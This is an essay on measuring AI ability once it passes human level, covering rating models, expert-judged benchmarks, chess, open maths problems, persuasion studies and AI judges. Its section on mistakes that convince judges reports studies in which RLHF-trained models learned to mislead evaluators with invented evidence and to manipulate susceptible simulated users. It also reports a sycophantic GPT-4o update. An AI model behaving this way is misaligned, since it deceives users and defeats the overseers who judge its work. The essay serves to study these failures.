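Human judgement of translations is slow and expensive, so developers often use programs to score them. Researchers test these programs by how well they agree with human judges. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested human raters the same way. They took one set of expert human ratings as ground truth and compared both the programs and other human raters with it.

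In the data from 2020, the best human raters ranked highest, but in 2023 and 2024 most human raters ranked below several programs. On the 2024 English-to-Spanish test, for example, one program put different translations of the same passage in the expected order 69 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the human raters.

The programs may be better judges, or they may have learned the habits of the experts who supplied the ground truth, as the classifier that scored 98 did. Proietti and colleagues say current tests can't distinguish these explanations. They cite researchers who achieved exceptionally high agreement by training a program to match the raters.

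The tests may also have been too easy. A program that assessed only a translation's fluency did at least as well as one group of human raters. It could not detect when a fluent sentence had the wrong meaning, so the translations in that test probably differed mostly in minor points of style. Proietti and colleagues consider it premature to claim parity, and recommend harder texts and better human ratings.

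### Producing, solving and verifying a task

In a test, someone produces a task, a person or machine solves it, and someone verifies the solution. Any of these steps can be the hardest. Hernández-Orallo uses the term "cognitive-judge problem" for the failure to distinguish the effort of producing and verifying from the effort of solving.

It may take a robot hours to get out of a maze, but a child can see whether it has. A proof that took years to find may take a day to check, and a computer can check it if the author writes it in a suitable formal language. A driver can easily confirm that a sat-nav's route leads to the right place, but someone has to compare it with many other routes to confirm that it is the fastest. A translated poem is also hard to check, because the judge has to understand both languages and appreciate the effects of the original.

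Judges can therefore recognise work that they couldn't have produced, which is why judgements of quality, unlike judgements of likeness, can measure progress beyond human level. If a machine finds a shorter proof than any mathematician has, mathematicians can still see that it is valid and shorter. But the advantage of judging over producing varies, and it may be small. Zouhar and colleagues observe that judging a translation at an expert level often requires the ability to translate at that level. For example, a judge who hasn't noticed that the nurses in the original are men won't notice the mistake in the Czech version.

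Their rules help by telling the judge where to look. To see how much difference this makes, they asked 22 people fluent in the relevant languages to give translations of 317 examples a mark out of 100, first without the rules and then with them.

| Translation | Mark without the rules | Mark with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 81 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77 | 68 |

The judges saw the same translations, but the gap grew from 4 points to 23. The contributors who wrote the rules also wrote the human translations, which may have favoured the human side, although judges were free to disagree with a rule. AI judges did worse without the rules. All six the researchers tried rated Gemini's translations above the human ones.

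Language models' average pass rate also rose from 7 to 90 per cent when they saw the rules before translating. Some rules more or less contained the answer, so the gain partly reflects the ability to follow a hint. When the models had to write their own rules first, they passed only 13 per cent, as they seldom found the mistakes to avoid without help.

Programs can give human judges some of the same help. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that people did a better job of rating translations when they started from errors that a good program had already marked.

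Producing the tasks also becomes harder as machines improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express a question's power to separate systems as φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*), where θ is the question's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best systems. The function φ is largest when these are equal, because a question that every system can answer, or that none can, doesn't separate them. The factor (1 − *z*), with *z* between 0 and 1, reduces this power if developers or their models have already been exposed to the question.

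In this model, each improvement in AI makes old questions less useful, and only scarce and expensive experts can write new ones. Esposito and Zhang assume, rather than prove, that the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. The assumption is plausible for law or literary translation but wrong for mazes, because a computer can generate larger ones at almost no cost and check the answers.

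### Turning votes into ratings

When people choose the better of two answers, they leave only a record of wins and losses. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such a record into a rating for each system. It gives every system a strength *s*, a positive number, and assumes that

chance that A beats B = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

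In this model, a system three times as strong as another wins 75 per cent of the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two unnamed chatbots, uses this model and converts the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings. On that scale, a system ten times as strong as another is 400 points higher, and one three times as strong is about 191 points higher.

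Comparing systems only with people becomes less informative as the systems improve. Suppose system A beats human experts 75 per cent of the time, system B beats A at the same rate, and so on. If the human experts have a rating of 1000, the model predicts the following results.

| System | Wins against the previous system | Wins against human experts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 75% | 1191 |
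| B | 75% | 90% | 1382 |
| C | 75% | 96.4% | 1573 |
| D | 75% | 98.8% | 1763 |

Each system is as far ahead of the previous one as A is ahead of people. When both are compared with people, however, D seems hardly better than C. Testers would need about 660 votes on each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. If they compared D directly with C, about 30 votes would be enough.

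Ratings of this kind can still rank systems past human level, and they have no maximum. They are also less arbitrary than a Pac-Man score, because a gap of 191 points always means a 75 per cent win rate. But only the gaps have meaning, since adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing. The gaps describe the preferences of particular voters on particular requests.

The model also assumes that one rating per system is enough to predict how any two will compare. If voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75 per cent of the time, it would give all three the same rating and wrongly predict that every contest was even. Listeners comparing synthetic voices showed a milder inconsistency. They preferred StyleTTS 2 to NaturalSpeech by far more than the two systems' results against recordings of human speech implied.

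Even when votes are consistent, ratings can rise only as long as voters notice the improvement. Suppose one system's answer is always better than another's, but voters notice this in only a share *v* of cases and guess in the rest. The better system then wins ½ + ½*v* of the votes. It wins 75 per cent if voters notice half the time, but only 55 per cent, a lead of 35 rating points, if they notice one time in ten. Flat ratings can therefore mean either that the systems have stopped improving or that voters can no longer tell.

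Voters may also respond to things that have little to do with whether an answer is right. In 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena added terms for length and formatting to their rating model, to estimate what the ratings would be if all answers had the same style. Length had the largest effect, and several chatbots changed rank. Such a correction only covers features that someone has thought to measure. It may also remove credit an answer deserves, since some answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needs.

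### Votes by professionals

Professional judges with plenty of time should notice more than casual users do. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe a test they built at OpenAI that uses such judges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A task might ask for a spreadsheet, a slide presentation or a technical drawing, and the files needed to produce it were included.

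For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the work of AI models with that of a human professional, without being told which was which. Professionals took seven hours on average to do a task, and graders took a little over an hour to make a comparison, so judging the work was much quicker than doing it but still took effort.

In the first results, graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. This was below parity, which is above 50 per cent when ties count for both sides. For example, if graders called a tenth of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, both sides would score 55 per cent.

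Scores rose quickly after that. According to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*, GPT-5.5 reached 84.9 per cent in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3 per cent. If these scores also include ties, GPT-5.5 lost 15.1 per cent of its comparisons. It would still have won more often than it lost against the professionals unless about 70 per cent of the comparisons were ties, which is hard to believe.

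Being ahead on this test doesn't mean that a model can do 85 per cent of a professional's job, because the tasks came with complete instructions and left out conversations with colleagues or clients. In real work, finding out what the client wants is often a large part of the task.

The graders agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. Suppose there are no ties, every pair is equally hard to judge, and each grader independently picks the better work with probability *p*. Two graders then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 71 per cent if *p* is about 82 per cent. A model that was better on every task would then win only about 82 per cent of the comparisons. GPT-5.5's score is slightly higher, perhaps because of ties, or because graders agree more often when one piece of work is clearly better. Even so,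 a score in the eighties may already be close to the highest a perfect model could get from such graders.

The graders' reasons show that a single win rate combines different qualities, including appearance and accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the researchers told it to check its work thoroughly and look at the finished pages. Appearance matters to clients, but a vote doesn't show whether a model won because its slides were neater or because its figures were right.

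The comparison was also not completely blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Graders who recognised a machine's work may have let that likeness judgement influence their judgement of its quality.

Patwardhan and colleagues say their test has no upper limit, because they can compare each model's work with that of stronger and stronger models instead of human professionals. The table of ratings shows why this works, provided that graders can still tell which model did better. OpenAI has since begun to report progress from one model to the next. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal version of the test with longer assignments.

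### Answers that physicians could not improve

Testers can ask whether an expert can improve the machine's answer, instead of asking which answer is better. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried this in *HealthBench*, another OpenAI test. For its 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians listed what a good answer should or shouldn't do, such as telling the user to call an ambulance. Each item adds or subtracts points, and a language model checks the answer against the list.

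The researchers also asked physicians to write the best answers they could. One group worked without AI. A second group saw answers from models of autumn 2024 and could edit them or start again. A third group did the same with answers from the newest models, from April 2025.

Physicians without AI scored lower than the models. Physicians who saw the older models' answers improved on them. Within about seven months, newer models' answers were good enough that physicians' changes no longer raised the score.

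This parity is hard to reach, because the physicians could keep everything good in the machine's answer and only had to add something or remove a mistake to improve it. The comparison also illustrates the gap between solving and verifying. Physicians wrote the lists, yet other physicians working alone left out much of what was on them. It is easier to name the points that matter in one case than to remember them all while writing a reply.

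However, the lists may have favoured machines. A long answer has more chances to cover the listed points, and physicians don't normally write long replies to strangers' messages. A higher score also doesn't show that patients would be healthier. An answer that covers the full list gets the maximum score, and a model would get no points for warning of a real danger that none of the physicians had thought of.

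### Mistakes that convince judges

Judges may not only miss that one answer is better than another but also prefer the worse one, and training can make this preference more likely. Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that a program trained on people's preferences predicts they will approve of. A model can earn more approval by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to spot.

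Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared how well models answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs before and after such training. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers established the truth from an answer key or by running the programs.

After the training, the models' answers convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Without being asked to mislead anyone, the models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple checks people were likely to try.

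Suppose a model is right half the time, and judges accept 90 per cent of its correct answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 65 per cent. If training leads judges to accept 64 per cent of the wrong answers and changes nothing else, approval rises to 77 per cent. Someone who saw only the approval rate would think the model had improved, although it is still right only half the time.

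The judges in this experiment had little time, and the models were small by today's standards. GDPval's graders spent over an hour on each comparison and would presumably have caught more of these mistakes. Researchers are also developing procedures for work that judges cannot assess as a whole. But any judge, however careful, misses some kinds of mistake, and training a model on that judge's approval rewards it for making them.

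Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) later trained models on approval from simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2 per cent of the users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating the others normally. A test on a random sample of users could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in practice.

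A related problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the influence of its other safeguards against flattery. Users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results.

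In both experiments, the researchers could see what had gone wrong because they had a measure other than approval. Wen and colleagues had the correct answers, and Williams and colleagues knew which simulated users were open to manipulation. OpenAI did not check for flattery in the tests it used to decide on the release. Its users' votes went up, but OpenAI could not tell from them whether the answers were better or only more agreeable.

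## Measures that continue past human level

A measure that continues past human level needs a ground truth that doesn't depend on users' opinions, as OpenAI's trouble with flattery shows. It also needs tasks harder than people can solve, because otherwise every system above a certain level gets full marks. Finally, it needs a well-defined scale with meaningful units, unlike the points in Pac-Man. Hernández-Orallo calls this the key issue in any attempt to extrapolate beyond people.

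A test can still be useful after AI systems reach human level on it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when the best systems' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score the test seems to allow. They leave human scores out of the definition because systems that all outperform people may still differ from one another. Nearly half of the 60 language-model tests they examined were saturated.

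### Chess results

In chess, the rules determine who has won, and nobody has to admire the moves. A rating system turns the results into a scale. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player who is 200 points ahead should average 0.76. After the game, the organisers multiply the difference between the actual and expected scores by a fixed number, often 10 for strong players, and add the result to the player's rating. The favourite therefore gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

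In chess, the difficulty of the test comes from the opponent, so once programs could beat every person, developers could still measure whether a new version was better than the last by playing it against other programs. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the leading programs are rated several hundred points higher on their own lists. But those lists are based almost entirely on games between programs, so the gap is a poor guide to how Carlsen would score against one. The rating difference between two programs that have played each other thousands of times is far more reliable.

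Chess has a ceiling that doesn't depend on people, since no program can do better than perfect play. Most experts believe perfect play leads to a draw, and the strongest programs already draw most of their games from the normal starting position. Organisers therefore often start games from openings that favour one side and have each program play both sides.

Computers have also worked out the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces by reasoning backwards from checkmate. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, far beyond what a grandmaster could find. A tester can take positions from the resulting database and know the right answers. This meets Hernández-Orallo's condition for breaking a ceiling, because a computer supplies both problems that people can't solve and the answers.

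### Predictions about patients

To put numbers on Hernández-Orallo's example of brain cancer diagnosis, suppose a doctor and two systems each make predictions for the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop cancer within five years.

| Predictor | Cases found, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 35 | 60 |
| System A | 40 | 50 |
| System B | 46 | 150 |

System A is better than the doctor on both counts, whatever the doctor thinks of its methods. System B finds six more cases than A but raises 100 more false alarms. Whether B is better than A depends on how much harm a missed tumour does compared with an unnecessary biopsy. Both columns count patients, so the units are meaningful, but combining them into a single ranking requires a value judgement. Hernández-Orallo's multidimensional space avoids this by giving each system and physician a position instead of a rank.

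Chance also limits these scores. If everything anyone can measure about a patient implies a 30 per cent risk, the best possible forecast is 30 per cent, and nobody can say which of ten such patients will fall ill. This limit applies equally to people and machines, but a new kind of scan or blood test could change it.

The ground truth also depends partly on opinion, because a pathologist usually decides whether a tissue sample is cancerous, and pathologists sometimes disagree. A correct warning can also lead to treatment that prevents the cancer, and the warning then counts as a false alarm. Testers can avoid that problem by running the system on old records of patients whose doctors never saw its predictions, which also saves them a five-year wait. But old records come from old scanners, so a system that does well on them may do worse on new patients.

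### Problems nobody has solved

An unsolved mathematical problem is beyond what people have managed so far, and a valid proof settles it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of such problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, runs a website that tracks them. He chose 68 of the site's 652 open problems, based on their interest and difficulty, for a test made with the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test, in which a system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

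Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced the test on 1 September, with 68 problems that were all unsolved in August 2026. Each system gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. In the first results, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two problems (3 per cent), and four other systems solved none. By the end of October, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI (2026). That count includes solutions found without AI, so it shows how fast the problems are being solved but not how good any one system is.

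A score of two problems to none is weak evidence that one system is better than another. If two equally good systems solved two such problems between them, the same system would solve both about half the time. Akhtar and colleagues' index of saturation, exp(−*R*²), illustrates the difficulty. *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the gap's standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they calculate that error as if a test of *n* questions had only √*n*. On the Erdős problems, the index is about 0.78 out of 1, which they would class as high, although the best system failed on 66 of the 68 problems. They use *stagnation* for cases like this, where the systems' scores are close together but far from the top of the scale.

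Counting solved problems also treats them as equal. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* (January 2026) reports the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". Many had never received serious attention, so a problem that stayed open for fifty years may not be hard. A system that solves every problem another does, plus others, is clearly ahead, but it is hard to compare a system that solves two difficult problems with one that solves five easier ones.

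The fixed list addresses some of Tao's other objections. He pointed out that people seldom report an AI's failures, and that some "new" solutions were already in the literature. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder explains that an OpenAI model had actually found an existing solution. On Epoch AI's list, every failure counts, and a mathematician who knows the field chose the problems before the systems tried them.

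Lean removes most of the need to trust whoever wrote a proof, but it doesn't replace all human judgement. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by Astra, including solutions to three of Erdős's problems, according to Quanta Magazine. SiliconANGLE notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that a formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters. A program could produce a flawless proof of a mistranslated statement. In FrontierMath Erdős, all the systems work from the same formal statements, so people need to check each translation only once.

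Mathematicians also prove things that nobody had proved before, so a system that solves an open problem may have done something that people could do too. To show that a system is superhuman at such problems, testers would need to know how many of the same 68 problems a group of mathematicians would solve with similar time and money ($300 would hire one mathematician for a few hours).

In a December 2026 forum post, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) called AI systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". djbinder wrote that an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. A forum post is weak support for such a large claim. Even if the proof is correct, it would show what a mathematician and a machine can do together, and djbinder's count of recent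 solutions likewise includes some by people who had heavy help from AI.

Each problem also stops being a test of what nobody has done once someone solves it. A later model may learn the solution from its training data and get the point for remembering it. Epoch AI says this can't have affected the systems it had tested by the end of October, because their training data ended in June 2026 or earlier, before anyone solved any of the problems. The test will need new problems as more are solved, but mathematicians have plenty of unsolved ones.

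### Changed minds and donations

An experimenter can measure persuasion by what people do afterwards, without asking them to judge the persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Its four experiments at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute involved 6,923 people and almost 19,000 typed conversations.

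In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, talked about it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Others had a neutral chat about something else, to show how much ratings changed without persuasion.

| Persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 points |
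| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Those who returned for coaching could question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they used more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual persuader did reliably better than the AI.

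Stated opinions are an imperfect measure because people may say what they think the researchers want to hear. The fourth experiment measured donations instead. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and Claude increased it by 21p.

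Like the interrogator in a Turing test, these people were subjects of the experiment, but their judgement of who was human did not affect the score. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that an AI can become more human-like and less persuasive at the same time. The AI normally answered in under a second with messages of nearly 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but it became 4.2 points less persuasive and only tied with the coached debaters. A developer who slowed the system down to raise its Turing test score would therefore probably reduce the donations it brought in.

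The scale extends above the scores of the people tested. It has upper limits, since nobody can give more than the whole pound and someone whose agreement is already at 95 can rise by only 5 points. But persuaders can be given harder tasks, such as winning over committed opponents. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

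A larger persuasive effect is not necessarily a better one, though. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect more closely than the number of *accurate* claims did. Listeners were also nearly unable to notice falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether the listener felt lied to. A persuader can therefore get the same score by being well informed or by lying fluently.

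Researchers could get closer to a measure of good advice by testing persuaders on questions with known answers and randomly assigning them to argue for or against the truth. Suppose one system moves people 12 points towards true claims and 12 towards false ones, and another moves them 9 towards true claims but only 2 towards false ones. The first is more persuasive, but the second leaves people better informed. For anyone who relies on a system's advice, the difference between its two effects, which is 0 points for the first system and 7 for the second, would be more useful than a measure of persuasiveness.

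Persuasion can also look more important right after a conversation than it does later. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The AI's lead over people was therefore real, but much smaller months later.

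### Levels based on the world's population

Money raised and games won have no common unit. Hernández-Orallo has since worked on a scale that could compare different abilities by taking its unit from people. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose levels that stand for the share of the world's population who would succeed at a task. If that share is *p*, then

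level = −log_B(*p*), which is the same as *p* = B^(−level).

With a base B of 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in 100,000 at level 5. The reference group is everyone alive, not just easily recruited students or online workers. If a system reached level 3 in reasoning and level 5 in knowledge, few people would match its reasoning, and far fewer would match its knowledge.

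Nobody can test the whole world, so Romero and colleagues started with published results from school tests and other exams. They gave language models each question, a description of the people who had taken it and the share who answered correctly, and asked them to estimate the share in a different population. To check the method, they had the models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as its younger members. The estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning questions and 12 to 16 on an international school test. On the school test, the subgroup's unadjusted results followed the full sample's more closely than the models' estimates did. Estimating results for all of humanity from a sample is harder than estimating a full sample's results from a subgroup.

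The exercise did show that the same level is not equivalent across different abilities. The original scales assumed a base of 10 for every ability, but the estimated base was about 32 for the volume of material in a task and about 5.1 for knowledge. The table shows how many people each level would represent in a world of 8.2 billion.

| Level | Volume (base 32) | Original assumption (base 10) | Knowledge (base 5.1) |
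|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 million | 820 million | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 250,000 | 8.2 million | 62 million |
| 5 | 244 | 82,000 | 2.4 million |
| 7 | fewer than 1 | 820 | 91,000 |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | 689 |

For some abilities, such as comprehension, the base was near 1, so questions marked as harder were barely harder for people. For these abilities, a question's level barely predicts how many people would succeed.

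The table also shows that the scale ends at tasks only one living person could do, which are at about level 9.9 with a base of 10. If nobody could do a task, *p* is zero and the formula gives no finite level. Nobody can multiply two 100-digit numbers in their head in ten seconds, or two 1,000-digit numbers in the same time. The formula can't show that the second task is harder, or that a machine that can do both is ahead of one that can do only the first.

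Testers could continue the scale by treating level 12 as a task that one person in a trillion would manage, if there were that many people. But they could never check this figure against results, and it would depend entirely on the curve they had fitted to easier tasks. Ordinary exams also provide the least evidence about the rarest abilities.

Romero and colleagues compare their approach to horsepower and to measuring length in feet. Engineers based the unit of power on horses and now use it for engines far stronger than any horse. This works because they can measure an engine's power by how fast it lifts a weight, with no horse present. But the population scale takes both its unit and the measurement itself from the share of people who succeed.

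The proposal includes written descriptions of what each level demands in 18 areas, and these could replace human results where questions become too hard for anyone. A language model uses them to assign a level to a question before anyone considers how many people could answer it. If researchers could extend the descriptions upwards and show that each new level is harder for machines by a regular amount, the levels would still have meaning beyond human ability. The human population would then set the size of the unit, as horses did for horsepower. Until then, the scale is most informative between the average person and the rarest human ability, a range that ordinary claims of "human level" treat as a single point.

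### Answers that nobody can assess whole

Lean can check a long proof only after someone has put both the problem and the proof into formal language. If a 50-page argument is in ordinary prose, there may be no available expert who can confirm all of it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call this situation the *post-comprehension regime*. By their definition, ordinary tests no longer measure real improvement in this regime, for at least one of four reasons: people can't reliably write hard enough questions, can't verify the reference answers, can't assess a system's answers as a whole, or can't tell a difficult question from a badly worded one.

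An error can be much easier to check than a proof. A reader who could not vouch for a 50-page proof may still be able to see that line 12 divides by zero. Marro and colleagues therefore count an answer as correct if no critic has pointed out a specific, checkable error in it. They call this *critique-resilient correctness*.

1. Model A writes a question and its own answer.
2. All the other models look for faults in both. If any objection succeeds, the testers discard the question. This stops A from asking something impossible or meaningless.
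3. Model B answers the question. If it gives up, A wins.
4. A either accepts B's answer, in which case B wins, or makes a specific objection with evidence, such as a counterexample. It may also object that a vital step is missing or too obscure to check.
5. The two models can argue about the objection for up to five turns each. Models that have no part in the dispute then vote on it.
6. If the vote isn't unanimous, people decide whether that one objection is right. A wins if it is, and B wins if it isn't. If they can't decide, the round doesn't count.

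There is no answer key, and human judges never have to certify the whole answer. A version of the Bradley–Terry model treats each question as an opponent. The chance that an answer survives is 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − θ))), where β is the strength of the model that answers and θ is the difficulty of the question. The testers infer each question's difficulty from which models fail it, rather than estimating it in advance.

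Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from the old GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which produced 352 questions and 2,464 answers. The human adjudicators had master's degrees or doctorates and spent about 90 hours on the disputes. The newest models ranked highest and GPT-3.5 ranked last. The ranking agreed well with results from three mathematics contests (correlations between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 means the same order). Ratings based on some of the questions predicted outcomes on the rest 92 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a forecast that ignored which models were involved.

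The method is meant for models that exceed what the adjudicators can understand, but this experiment had no such models to test it on. The researchers instead let weaker models settle the disputes about stronger ones. Even with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the ranking hardly changed. That is encouraging, although the human adjudicators whose verdicts served as the standard were allowed to use language models themselves, and nobody had trained the competitors to mislead a judge.

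An upheld objection shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer that survives may still contain an error that critics missed. The score therefore partly depends on how easy a model's mistakes are to find. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and critics find 90 per cent of its errors, so 64 per cent of its answers survive. Another is right 55 per cent of the time, but critics find half its errors, so 77.5 per cent of its answers survive. The less accurate model scores higher. This could also happen when training on human approval taught models to make convincing mistakes.

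Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by taking answers that nobody had shown to be wrong and comparing pairs that addressed the same question. In about 4 per cent of the pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was false. Nearly all the contradictions involved weaker models. This check can't detect a mistake that appears in both answers, and models trained on similar data may well make some of the same mistakes.

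The testers can at least rerun the same questions with better critics, so an answer that survives criticism today may fail next year. The test can therefore become stricter without new questions, which ordinary benchmarks need when the old ones become too easy. But its scores depend on the critics used, so a lower score in a later year could mean that the critics have improved and the model has not changed.

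The method also needs a field in which a critic can show a mistake in a small part of the answer. In software, one input that crashes a program is enough to show a mistake. In a translation, a critic can point to the word that wrongly makes two male nurses female, but no single sentence accounts for a flat tone throughout a novel. Marro and colleagues warn against using their method for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis. A plan to reform a health service might be bad because of what it leaves out or how its parts work together, even if it contains no false statements.

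### Machines as judges

Hernández-Orallo's proposal for machine judges has two versions. The first, which he calls *Turing testing*, keeps the imitation. The judge chooses each question based on the earlier answers, and learns from its mistakes when it finds out which participant was the real one. The second, *adversarial testing*, has no imitation, and a machine tester only tries to discover how able a system is.

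The adversarial tester looks for questions that are neither too hard nor too easy. Its aim is not to make the system fail, since impossible questions would easily do that. In the standard theory of adaptive tests, a question that a system has a probability *p* of answering correctly gives information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is a half and about 0.01 when *p* is 99 per cent, so one well-chosen question can give as much information as about 25 easy ones. Marro and colleagues use a different method to prevent impossible questions. They reward the questioner when others fail, but make it answer its own question first.

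Choosing between Hernández-Orallo's two schemes involves a trade-off. With a reference to imitate, the experimenters always know the right verdict because they know which participant is the machine. A judge can therefore train on as many examples as the experimenters can collect and become much better than any person at measuring likeness, but likeness has a ceiling. Removing the reference removes the ceiling, but then the experimenters don't always know the right verdict. They can check automatically whether a robot has left a maze, but not whether it has written a good legal opinion.

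Developers often fill that gap by having an existing language model judge the answers of a new one. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the systems it marks get those same 80 right plus some of the other 20. The judge marks an answer as correct if it matches its own, so a system loses a mark for each of the other 20 questions it gets right.

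| System | Correct answers | Answers the judge marks as correct |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 90 |
| Y | 95 | 85 |
| Flawless | 100 | 80 |

The best system comes last for the same reason the flawless bird-watching program did, except that the faulty labels now come from a machine. Real judges don't usually reverse a ranking completely, but Dorner and colleagues found that a judge model with 79 per cent accuracy got the order of ten leading models badly wrong on a well-known test of knowledge.

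A judge that is right most of the time may still be unable to rank the best systems reliably. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the truth in a share *r* of cases, its estimate of a system's score can be wrong by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. It is therefore certain to put two systems in the right order only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). For a judge that is right 90 per cent of the time, that means a gap of more than 20 percentage points, but the best systems often differ by one or two.

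Testers can correct the judge's score with a small number of reliable marks. The judge marks a large set of answers, experts mark a few of the same answers, and testers adjust the judge's overall score by the average difference between the two on those few. How much expert work this saves depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the true ones. With an unlimited supply of machine marks, the correction reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² times the variance from the expert marks alone, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of expert marks by 1 / (1 − ρ²).

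Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it marks, this factor can't exceed 2. Testers who would have needed 1,000 expert verdicts still need at least 500, even if the judge marks a million answers. In practice they may save far less. For system X in the table, the judge's marks are nearly unrelated to the true ones, and the saving is about 1 per cent. People most want to test the newest systems, which are also the most likely to be better than any available judge.

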